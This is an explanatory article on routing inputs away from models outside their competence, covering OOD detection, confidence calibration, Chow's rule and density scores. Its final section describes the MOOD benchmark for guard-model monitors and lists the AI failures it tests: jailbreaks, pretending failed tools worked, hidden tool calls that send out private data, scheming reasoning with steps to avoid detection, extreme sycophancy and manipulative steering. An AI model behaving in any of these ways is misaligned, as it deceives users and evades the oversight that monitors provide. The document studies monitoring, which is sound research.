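# Routing tasks away from a model when inputs fall outside its competence

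## When a model should not answer: signals, actions and measures

Some AI systems check each input, or the model's first attempt at it, for signs that the model will handle it badly. If they find such signs, they decline the task, pass it to another model or hand it to a person. Researchers worked out the basic rule for these decisions in the 1950s, and developers now build similar checks into chatbots, hospital screening programmes and driverless taxis.

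A question about a stranger's birthday is a simple example of an input that a model should route elsewhere. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model (LLM), for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A search tool or anyone who knows Kalai could have handled the question better.

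A model's competence is the set of inputs on which its error rate is acceptable for the task, and the birthday lies outside it. An error rate that is acceptable for film recommendations would be alarming for drug doses. A model can also lose competence across many inputs at once through distribution shift, which is a change between the data on which developers trained or calibrated a system and the data it receives in use. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learned on dry, sunny roads and then encounters a blizzard.

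A single input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike those in a stated reference dataset, usually the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. Somebody has to choose the reference, so the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines "distribution" according to the application. The model may still be able to give the right answer for an OOD input, as when a classifier of animal photographs receives a cartoon of a cat. But no right answer is available when a classifier that can only output "cat" or "dog" receives a picture of an aeroplane.

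### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Models tend to do well on inputs that resemble their training data and worse as inputs become less similar to it. But they sometimes fail on similar inputs and succeed on dissimilar ones.

A model can still perform well on inputs unlike its training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, took an image classifier that was 94% accurate on ordinary small photographs and tested it on increasingly bright copies. Accuracy fell to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Even the first set of brightened copies differed from anything in the training set, but a system that rejected them all would discard mostly correct answers. Models can also differ widely on the same unusual input. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) describes tests in which GPT-4 scored about 96 out of 100 at restoring sentences in which every word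 had its letters scrambled, while Falcon-180b, another large model of the time, scored 13. No measure of how unusual the input was, computed from the text alone, could have revealed that difference.

Inputs that look familiar can still be hard for a model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. Small changes in wording also mattered. In one family of four closely matched spatial puzzles, 15 of the models failed the same version. That version produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three produced 11 in total.

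Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, found the same thing under tighter control. For example, two questions can share the premise "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book." The first adds that Jane isn't watching and asks whether John is reading. The second adds that John isn't reading and asks whether Jane is watching. The words are nearly identical and both conclusions follow. On average, Mistral's 8x7B model put 87% of its probability on the right answer to questions of the first form, and 2% on the right answer to questions of the second. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text's tokens (word fragments) on average, did not reliably indicate how well models reasoned.

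Guérin and colleagues also measured how many errors a safety system would miss if it relied on OOD detection. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejected every unusual image and accepted every ordinary one, across 27 datasets and two networks. When the unusual images came from classes the network had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on ordinary images. It did worse when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. Improving OOD detection cannot close this gap, because the simulated detector was already perfect.

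### Two signals, three actions

A system can check for problems in the model's answer or in the input. A confidence signal is a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. It may come from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, from agreement between several sampled answers, or from asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. A density score measures how unusual an input is compared with a reference dataset, whether or not the model would answer it correctly. Perplexity can serve as a density score, as can Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre of a dataset scaled by how much the data vary in each direction.

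A density score and a model's stated confidence can disagree completely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked fifteen models for the colour of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, with four options. The wording is ordinary, so a density score would probably not flag the question. But on unknowable questions like this one, the stronger models tended to state a confidence of 25%, the chance of a blind guess, which is the signal a routing system needs.

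High confidence does not always mean that an input is within a model's competence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cat-or-dog classifier may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane happens to share the features that separate dogs from cats. Density scores do not always solve this problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance in the network's internal features was barely better than guessing at separating the dogs from the training classes, because its training had not required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. They also note that, by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input *x* came from some other source depend on the ratio p(*x* | other source) / p(*x* | reference data), and a density score supplies only the denominator.

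When a signal looks bad, the system can abstain (decline to answer), escalate the task to another model, usually a more capable one, or defer to a person. Abstention is the easiest of these to build but also the easiest to overdo. Goel and colleagues observe that a policy that always stops is safe but useless. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) describes methods that train the predictor and the deferral policy together, so that the decision to defer can reflect how good the recipient is as well as how doubtful the model's answer looks.

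The signals available depend on when the system decides. A router chooses which model or person handles an input, and it may choose before any model has answered. It then has only the question and what its designers know about each model's price and past performance. A cascade runs models in sequence, calling the next only if a signal about the current answer is poor. It can therefore use token probabilities or run a checker over the answer, as Moslem and Kelleher (2026) explain in their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) notes that a one-step router can pick from a broad pool of models but cannot revise its choice after seeing the answer, while a conventional cascade can reconsider but usually calls models in a fixed order.

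A cascade also discards the small model's drafts on questions it escalates, but this often adds little to the total cost. Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per question and a large one costs 20, and the small model gives the final answer to 70% of questions under either design. A router costs 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 units per question, ignoring the cost of the router itself. A cascade costs 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units. The user waits longer for answers to escalated questions, and that delay may matter more than the extra 0.3 units.

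### Chow's rule

How bad must a signal be before the system gives up on an answer? Chow's answer, from 1957, starts from costs. Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost *w*, and a referral (or an abstention) cost *r*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average, and referring costs *r* for certain. Answering is at least as cheap when

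(1 − *p*) × *w* ≤ *r*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ 1 − *r*/*w*.

If a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and a referral a loss of 1, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. An answer with a 0.8 chance of being right has an expected loss of 2, twice that of a referral. An answer with a 0.95 chance has an expected loss of 0.5, so the model should give it.

Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for grading language models. They instruct the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, then give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At *t* = 0.9 the deduction is 9. Subtracting each score from 1 gives 0 for a right answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 10 for a mistake, the same values as in the example above. Most tests deduct nothing for mistakes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they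 reviewed used plain right-or-wrong grading, under which a guess never scores lower than "I don't know".

A model left to set its own confidence threshold for answering may set it low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, a Google model, was more likely to abstain than answer only when its confidence was below about 39%. Under Chow's rule, that threshold makes sense if a referral is about 61% as bad as an error, a ratio few hospitals or banks would accept.

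One of the rule's two assumptions is that *p* is the true probability, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible to know exactly in practice. However, an estimate of *p* only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

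The rule also assumes that a referral costs the same whoever receives it. But a call to a larger model may cost a fraction of a cent, while a specialist may charge for half an hour. Either may also be wrong, so *r* has to include the cost of the recipient's mistakes. Some later versions of the rule let the referral cost vary by input, and the threshold varies with it.

### Calibration

A confidence signal is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Language models are often poorly calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%.

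The average hides the fact that the models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In a task that asked for a person's age at death to within one year, they stated 34% confidence on average when their true chance of being right was under 10%. A fixed confidence threshold will therefore tend to let the model answer too many hard inputs, which most need review, and route easy ones away unnecessarily.

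Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. A model that guesses randomly among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. Five of their fifteen models scored worse, including some with reasonable accuracy.

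Inaccurate probabilities can still rank inputs usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its mean stated chance was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Letting the model pick the problems probably widened this gap, because the selection favours overestimates. Still, it solved 24% of the problems it had rated at 75% or above and only 7% of the rest. The ratings were therefore useful for ranking problems, but would have failed as inputs to Chow's rule. A 90% threshold would have kept only one problem, which the model did not solve.

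### Measuring a routing rule on ten inputs

The table below uses invented data and lists ten inputs to a chatbot in order of confidence. The unusualness rank stands in for a density score, and 10 is the most unusual.

| Input | Confidence | Unusualness rank | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.99 | 1 | right |
| Days between two dates | 0.97 | 3 | right |
| Sentence with scrambled letters | 0.95 | 8 | right |
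| Recipe converted to metric | 0.92 | 5 | right |
| Famous riddle with one detail changed | 0.88 | 2 | wrong |
| Question typed without spaces | 0.85 | 7 | right |
| Summary of a lease clause | 0.75 | 6 | right |
| Message in a home-made cipher | 0.70 | 10 | wrong |
| Proverb in Old Norse | 0.55 | 9 | right |
| Birthday of a little-known professor | 0.40 | 4 | wrong |

Suppose the system keeps every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 and refers the rest. It keeps six of the ten inputs, so its coverage, the share of inputs it keeps, is 60%. The model gets one of those six wrong, so the system's selective risk, the error rate on the inputs it keeps, is 1/6, or 17%. The system should refer the three inputs the model gets wrong. It refers two of them, so its recall is 67%. It also refers two of the seven inputs the model gets right, so its false positive rate is 29%. The last column applies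 a penalty of 10 for each error and 1 for each referral.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Recall | False positive rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer everything) | 100% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 22% | 33% | 0% | 21 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 17% | 67% | 29% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0% | 100% | 43% | 6 |

Each step down the table lowers both risk and coverage. The best row depends on the costs. If an error cost only 2 units, the 0.5 threshold would have the lowest cost of the four, at 5 units, compared with 6 for the strict 0.9 threshold.

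AUROC measures how good a signal is without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the positive cases are wrong answers, and lower confidence counts as a higher score. Three wrong answers and seven right ones make 21 pairs, and the wrong answer has the lower confidence in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. The unusualness rank flags the cipher but not the riddle or the birthday, and it puts the wrong answer higher in only 10 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.48.

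Halving every confidence in the table would wreck the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.81, because the order would not change. For the same reason, the geometry forecasts of Khaitan and colleagues could be so far off and still reach an AUROC of 0.714. An AUROC also depends on what researchers count as positive. Many OOD studies count unusual inputs, and a detector can score close to 1 on these while missing errors like the riddle one.

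Chow followed the 1957 rule with a 1970 analysis of the trade-off between coverage and risk, showing how errors fall as rejections rise. El-Yaniv and Wiener named the subject "selective classification" in 2010. According to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), they began with the extreme case of a classifier that makes no errors on the inputs it keeps. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the approach to modern image models. The user sets a tolerable risk, and the method rejects as many inputs as it must to stay within that limit. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the method could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the correct label would be missing from the model's five best guesses no more than 2% of the time, but it had to reject about 40% of the images.

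## Density scores for unusual inputs to summarisation and translation models

Until 2022, researchers had tested density scores mostly on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Models that write text can go wrong in far more ways. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough test on such models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. One of their models, trained to summarise BBC news, summarised some CNN articles only as "All images are copyrighted". They wanted a score that needed little compute to flag inputs from unfamiliar sources, and they tested whether it could also identify bad summaries and translations. It was much better at flagging unfamiliar inputs than at identifying bad outputs.

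The summariser was PEGASUS, a Google model trained further on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The translator was a smaller model trained on English–French sentence pairs. Both models have an encoder, which turns the input into internal activations, and a decoder, which uses those activations to write the output.

### Fitting a Gaussian to a model's activations

The encoder produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token of the input. Ren and colleagues averaged these vectors, so each document became one point *z* in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They did this for 10,000 BBC articles (and 100,000 sentences in the translation case), then fitted a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the cloud of points. The mean μ gives the centre of the cloud, and the covariance matrix Σ records how far the points spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis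 distance of a new document is

MD(*z*) = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ).

This is the squared form of the distance, which ranks documents in the same order. The Σ⁻¹ in the middle shrinks differences in directions where the training documents vary a lot and magnifies them where the documents hardly vary. A Gaussian's density depends on the same quantity:

−log *p*(*z*) = ½ MD(*z*) + a constant.

Ranking documents by distance gives the same order as ranking them by how improbable they are under the Gaussian. The method also works on outputs. Ren and colleagues averaged the decoder's vectors over the tokens of a summary and measured the distance from that average to a second Gaussian, which they fitted to the human-written summaries.

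A document can lie far from the centre for reasons that have little to do with its source. To correct for this, they fitted a background Gaussian to a broad sample of web text and subtracted the distance to it:

RMD(*z*) = MD(*z*) − MD₀(*z*).

In an invented two-dimensional space, the first dimension tracks a document's length and the second tracks how conversational it is. (Real activations have no such labels.) News articles centre on (0, 0), with a variance of 9 in length and 1 in conversational tone. Web documents centre on (0, 4), with variances of 9 and 4. If the two dimensions vary independently, a document's distance from a group's centre is found by dividing the squared gap in each dimension by the group's variance in that dimension, then adding the two results.

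| Document | Position | Distance from news | Distance from web text | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news article | (3, 0) | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Chat transcript | (0, 3) | 9 | 0.25 | 8.75 |
| Very long news article | (9, 0) | 9 | 13 | −4 |

The ordinary article and the transcript are both three units from the centre of the news cloud. But news varies little in tone, so the transcript gets a distance of 9 and the article only 1, which makes the article's density about 55 (*e*⁴) times the transcript's. The plain distance is the same for the transcript and the very long article. The relative distance differs, because length varies as much on the web as in the news, so the two length terms cancel.

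The cancelling has a cost. An article at (90, 0), thirty standard deviations longer than average, would also score −4 and pass as ordinary.

Half the relative distance equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of *p*(*z* | web text) / *p*(*z* | news). This is the ratio that Li and colleagues say a detector needs, except that web text stands in for whatever other source the input may have come from. How well it works depends on how closely the unusual inputs resemble web text.

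### Telling one source from another

Ren and colleagues gave the summariser documents from five other collections: two of news, one of Reddit stories and two of conversations. They compared the distances with the perplexity of the model's summary. This version of perplexity depends on the probabilities the model gave its own output tokens, so it is closer to a confidence signal than to a measure of how unusual the document is. The AUROCs below treat documents from the other collections as positives.

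| Test documents | Perplexity of output | Distance, input | Relative distance, input | Relative distance, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| News from 38 publishers | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Reddit stories | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forum conversations | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Casual chats | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model gave higher probabilities to its summaries of these than to its summaries of BBC articles. The relative distance did well everywhere, and the background correction helped most on the news collections, where the plain distance was weakest.

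On translation, the relative distance of the input had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of the nine test sets, while perplexity had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66. On the ninth, a set of legal texts, relative distance scored 0.39 and no method did much better than guessing. Ren and colleagues found that the legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did.

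Failing to flag the legal texts would have done no harm, because the model translated them better than anything else. They scored 0.78 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 0.67 for held-out sentences from the training source and 0.49 for passages from the Koran. The relative distance did mark news sentences from a 2014 translation contest as unusual, with an AUROC of 0.80, so a system that refused unusual inputs would have discarded them. But the model translated them well, scoring 0.73 on BLEURT, which is above the held-out sentences, although BLEU, an older measure, puts them slightly below.

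### Filtering out bad summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues next tested whether the scores could predict quality. Paid raters judged the model's summaries of 100 documents from each of four collections on a scale of 1 to 5. Divided by five, the ratings averaged 0.70 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN and Daily Mail, 0.45 for Reddit stories and 0.38 for casual chats. Quality fell as the documents became less like BBC news, so even a score that only identified the collection would have predicted quality to some extent.

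The table gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues combined the two scores by converting each to a percentile rank and adding the ranks.

| Score | BBC articles only | Casual chats only | All four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
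| Both | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Each collection has 100 documents, so the smallest of these figures could be noise, but the pattern is clear enough. Perplexity helped on familiar documents but barely helped on chats, while the distance was nearly useless on familiar documents and did better on chats. The distance probably did better there because very bad summaries, such as repetitive ones, produce activations unlike those of a proper summary.

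The distance was less helpful within the translation sets. Among the Koran passages and the information technology texts, sentences scored as more familiar were, if anything, translated slightly worse (τ of −0.07 and −0.06), while perplexity had a τ of at least 0.22 in every set.

Ren and colleagues then discarded the outputs with the worst scores and measured the average quality of the rest. For summaries, filtering by relative distance beat filtering by perplexity at almost every discard rate. For translations, perplexity was better until they had discarded about 65% of the outputs. Combining the two scores worked best at nearly all rates in both tasks, and on translation it slightly beat COMET, a separate network trained on human ratings of translations.

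Much of the success of combining the distance with perplexity comes from the mix of documents. Three quarters of the rated summaries came from outside the BBC. A news site that mostly summarises its own articles would be closer to the first column of the table, where adding the distance gained nothing.

A method can be better at detecting unusual inputs but worse at predicting output quality. Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the activations of BBC summaries from those of summaries of web text. It detected CNN and Daily Mail articles better than the relative distance did, with an AUROC of 0.99 against 0.96. But over all four collections, its τ with human ratings was only 0.21, compared with 0.39 for the relative distance. The classifier gave nearby and distant sources much the same score, which lost information about how far quality was likely to fall.

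### Why a likely input can be unfamiliar

Perplexity's failure on CNN articles has a precedent in work on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow to estimate the density of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of animals and vehicles, although a sensible density model should have done the opposite. It needed only 2.39 bits per pixel value to encode the house numbers, compared with 3.46 for the animals and vehicles, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average house number was more likely by about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 2³³⁰⁰. Two other kinds of image model gave the same result. The effect did not occur in reverse, when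 a model was trained on house numbers and tested on animals and vehicles.

For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap in density scores between the two datasets to the datasets' means and variances and the shape of the model's density. House-number images vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles and fall near the middle of the range those photographs cover, where the density is high.

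A plain Gaussian also has its highest density at the mean, but almost none of the data lie near it because that region is such a small part of the space. In a space with *d* dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the points used to fit the Gaussian averages *d*. The translation model's activations have 512 dimensions, so its training sentences have an average squared distance of 512. A sentence whose activations fell exactly on the mean would have a distance of 0, and a detector that flags only large distances would rank it as the most familiar sentence, even though hardly any real sentences land near there.

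Subtracting a background score removes some of this error, because an image or sentence that is easy to predict for general reasons, such as having little detail, tends to be likely under the background model too.

### Larger models and mathematical problems

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, applied the test to LLaMA, a family of LLMs from Meta with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. They used the activations at the last token instead of an average. In the "far" tests, the unusual inputs came from a different task, such as factual questions given to a model whose reference data were film reviews. In the "near" tests, all the inputs were requests to a bank, with half of the request types used as the reference and the other half treated as unusual, so a transfer request might be familiar while a balance request was unusual.

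Even the smallest model, with no extra training, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the far tests. On the banking requests it reached 0.90 with Mahalanobis distance, and the largest model reached 0.95. Token probabilities were much less reliable before extra training, partly because the models often failed to produce class names.

Liu and colleagues report that cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, worked best. With plenty of reference data, it scored only slightly higher than Mahalanobis distance, at 0.964 against 0.958 on banking requests after extra training. The gap was larger when data were scarce. With one example of each request type, cosine distance scored 0.91, while Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.5, because a single example gives no information about spread and so no usable Σ.

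They explain the success of cosine distance by the variety of directions in which LLaMA's vectors point. In RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, the average cosine similarity between two sentences was 0.999, so nearly all sentences pointed the same way and direction carried little information. For LLaMA the average was 0.47, which is still well above the 0 expected for vectors spread evenly in all directions, but leaves much more room to tell sentences apart.

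These tests suit density scores because the model had no correct label to give for an unusual input. A model that can answer in free text is not limited to a fixed list of labels, so it may or may not be able to handle an unfamiliar request.

Density scores did much worse on mathematics. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, fitted a Gaussian to the vectors for problems from one branch of mathematics and tried to detect problems from another. The AUROC was 0.51 for precalculus problems with algebra as the reference, and 0.38 for number theory problems with counting and probability as the reference. The vectors reflected shared symbols more than shared mathematics. "2+3+4=?" had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with an expression that multiplies powers of *x* and *y*, but only 0.65 with "8-0+9=?".

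The output distance helped little because answers in mathematics are often short strings of digits, and different problems can have the same answer. For example, 1 + 3 and the integral of *x* from 1 to 3 both equal 4. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how activations change through the model, by computing the Mahalanobis distance at each layer and averaging the size of the change from one layer to the next. In a Llama 2 model they had trained on arithmetic word problems, the activations for familiar problems stabilised in the later layers, while those for unfamiliar problems kept changing. The new score had an AUROC of 0.93 on other sets of simple word problems, compared with 0.60 for the input distance and 0.45 for the output distance.

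The detector recognised unfamiliar problems well but was still a weak guide to whether the model got the answer right. Its τ with correctness was 0.16, about twice that of the best older score. τ could not have reached 1 because an answer is either right or wrong, but 0.16 is still low.

### Whether distance is the right thing to measure

Li and colleagues argue that refining these distances will not solve the problem. An input from an entirely different source can produce ordinary activations, like the dog images that their network barely separated from its training classes. It can also get a confident label, like the aeroplane classified as "dog".

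Another of their demonstrations uses one dimension. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unusual ones follow an identical curve centred on 2. A perfect density model of the familiar inputs ranks everything by its distance from 0, so it treats −2 as just as unusual as 2, although unusual inputs almost never fall at −2. Its AUROC is 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the familiar inputs very badly, but it then ranks larger numbers as more unusual, and the AUROC rises to 0.92, the best that any score could achieve. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with the features of real photographs, where detection of unusual images steadily improved as they made a density model fit the familiar images less well.

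Li and colleagues also tested whether the features contained enough information to tell familiar images from unusual ones. They trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both, an advantage no real detector has. On the hardest image set, its AUROC stayed below 0.95, even with features from a very large vision model. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong, because a more flexible classifier might have found distinctions that the linear one missed.

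Guérin and colleagues showed with a simulated perfect detector that knowing an input's source would not be enough for routing. Li and colleagues tested a language model that was 96% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold on its uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar inputs also accepted more than 95% of inputs from a second dataset, SNLI. Li and colleagues count this as a failure. But SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so a router may have been right to keep those inputs, depending on how many the model got wrong.

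#### Keeping the individual tokens

Some failures of density scores may come from averaging a text's token vectors. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-token texts. The tokens of a familiar text are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those of an unusual text are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so a distance based on the average cannot separate them.

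Their method starts by rewriting the Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions *w*ⱼ:

MD = Σⱼ (*w*ⱼᵀ*z* − *w*ⱼᵀμ)².

It then replaces the plain average with one that gives more weight to tokens pointing along *w*ⱼ. A token with vector *v* gets a weight proportional to exp(β *w*ⱼᵀ*v*), so β = 0 gives the plain average. For example, with direction (1, 1) and β = 1, the token at (1, 1) in the familiar text gets 98% of the weight, and the weighted average projects to 1.93. In the unusual text, both tokens are at right angles to the direction, so their weights are equal and the projection is 0. The squared gap between the projections is about 3.7, whereas the two texts looked identical under the plain average. The method learns useful directions from familiar data alone, though it can also learn from examples of unusual text.

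Hofmann and colleagues repeated the summarisation tests of Ren and colleagues. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of BBC articles, the older input distance accepted 92% of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the new method accepted 13%. The improvement on translation was small. The best older method accepted 77% of unusual sentences on average, and the new one accepted 70%.

In the translation tests, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.91 on film subtitles, whereas Ren and colleagues had reported 0.36 for the same kind of text. The two groups trained their own translation models for very different lengths of time, which may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot assume that a score will perform as well on another model as it did in published tests. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity suits translation because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has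 good summaries, so low token probabilities are more likely to indicate a real problem.

The new method answers one part of the objection by recovering distinctions that the tokens carry but averaging removes. It cannot recover distinctions that the model never learned. Hofmann and colleagues also still define an unusual input as one whose density falls below a threshold, a definition that Li and colleagues reject. Adding examples of unusual text improves detection, but the examples have to resemble the unusual inputs that appear later. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other", it recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters.

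Hofmann and colleagues note further obstacles with LLMs. Developers often keep the training data secret, and the data are so broad that text outside them is hard to find. Training also happens in several stages, so it is unclear which data should serve as the reference. Researchers who apply density scores to chatbot conversations have to choose their own reference set.

#### Looking for wrong answers instead

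Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, keep some of the geometry of OOD detection but change the target to wrong answers. As an LLM writes, its activations at each step determine which token is the most likely to come next. One of their two scores measures how far the activations would have to move before a different token took the lead. For the leading token *a* and an alternative *b*, the distance is approximately

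|(*w*ₐ − *w*_b)ᵀ*z* + (bias of *a* − bias of *b*)| / ‖*w*ₐ − *w*_b‖,

where *w*ₐ and *w*_b are the weights with which the model scores the two tokens. The method divides this by the distance of *z* from a central point, then averages over the likeliest alternatives and over all the steps of the answer. A small result means that the model was close to writing something else, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of a likely error.

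On questions that need reasoning, the score detected wrong answers better than perplexity did. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the score's AUROC was 0.69 on common-sense questions and 0.76 on school mathematics, compared with 0.63 and 0.70 for perplexity. The score also beat methods that compare several sampled answers, and it added less than 3% to the time per token.

This score keeps very little of the original density idea. The central point was meant to be the mean of the training data, which nobody can compute for most LLMs. Liu and colleagues replaced it with the point where the model comes closest to favouring no token over another, which is zero for this Llama model. They compared the two options for their other score, which uses the same central point. With a mean estimated from training questions, that score's AUROC on the common-sense questions was 0.63, slightly below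 perplexity's. Using zero instead raised it to 0.66. The scores work as confidence signals, and information about familiar data did not improve them.

This method avoids Li and colleagues' objection because it doesn't try to detect unusual inputs, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a router. Their warning about confident mistakes still applies, since a model's activations can be far from any point where its chosen token would change, even while it writes something false. The method's advantage over others can also shrink on trivia questions, where an answer may be only a few tokens long, leaving few steps to average over.

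## The MOOD benchmark: density monitors on chatbot conversations

LLM training data are broad and mostly secret, so researchers can rarely be sure that a prompt is OOD for a chatbot. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs as blurred.

Researchers can avoid the problem by building a model whose training data they know completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a language model from scratch on stories written by GPT-4, which should contain hardly any typos. The researchers then put a typo into a chosen share of the words. They could be fairly sure the altered text was new to the model and could control how far it departed from the training data. But a model trained only on these stories does not represent a chatbot well.

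Another option is to choose a reference much narrower than the training data. An early example is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which fitted a Gaussian to a model's activations on ordinary requests for help, then tested whether harmful prompts lay further from the centre. The score was the Mahalanobis distance minus a second distance that ignored correlations between dimensions. It did not depend on which harmful prompts the developers had collected, but its AUROC reached only about 0.85, in the middle layers of a 52-billion-parameter model. Showing the detector ten harmful prompts raised this to 0.94. With ten examples, even a 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, so the examples helped about as much as making the model 4,000 times larger.

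In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) controlled what the monitor had learned instead of what the chatbot had learned. They started with guard models, which are classifiers that read a conversation and estimate how likely it is to be unsafe. Some products use similar classifiers to decide when to switch to another model. Existing guard models are trained on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find a kind of failure that is new to them, and any that researchers did find would probably be added to the next version's training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a narrow dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of it. They call the benchmark MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

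### The training set and the seven failures

The guard models were trained on about 85,000 conversations, with prompts from HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' public dataset. An LLM wrote replies with different levels of harmful intent, and another model scored how harmful each reply was to create a safe set and an unsafe set.

| Test set | What happens | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A prompt designed to get round safety training succeeds | 583 |
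| Missing tools | The model pretends that a failed or non-existent tool worked | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | The model uses a tool without telling the user, for example to send out private data | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | The model writes code with security holes | 1,998 |
| Scheming | The model's written reasoning contains a harmful plan and steps to avoid detection | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | The model flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 2,203 |
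| Controlling | The model subtly steers the user towards harmful actions | 1,499 |

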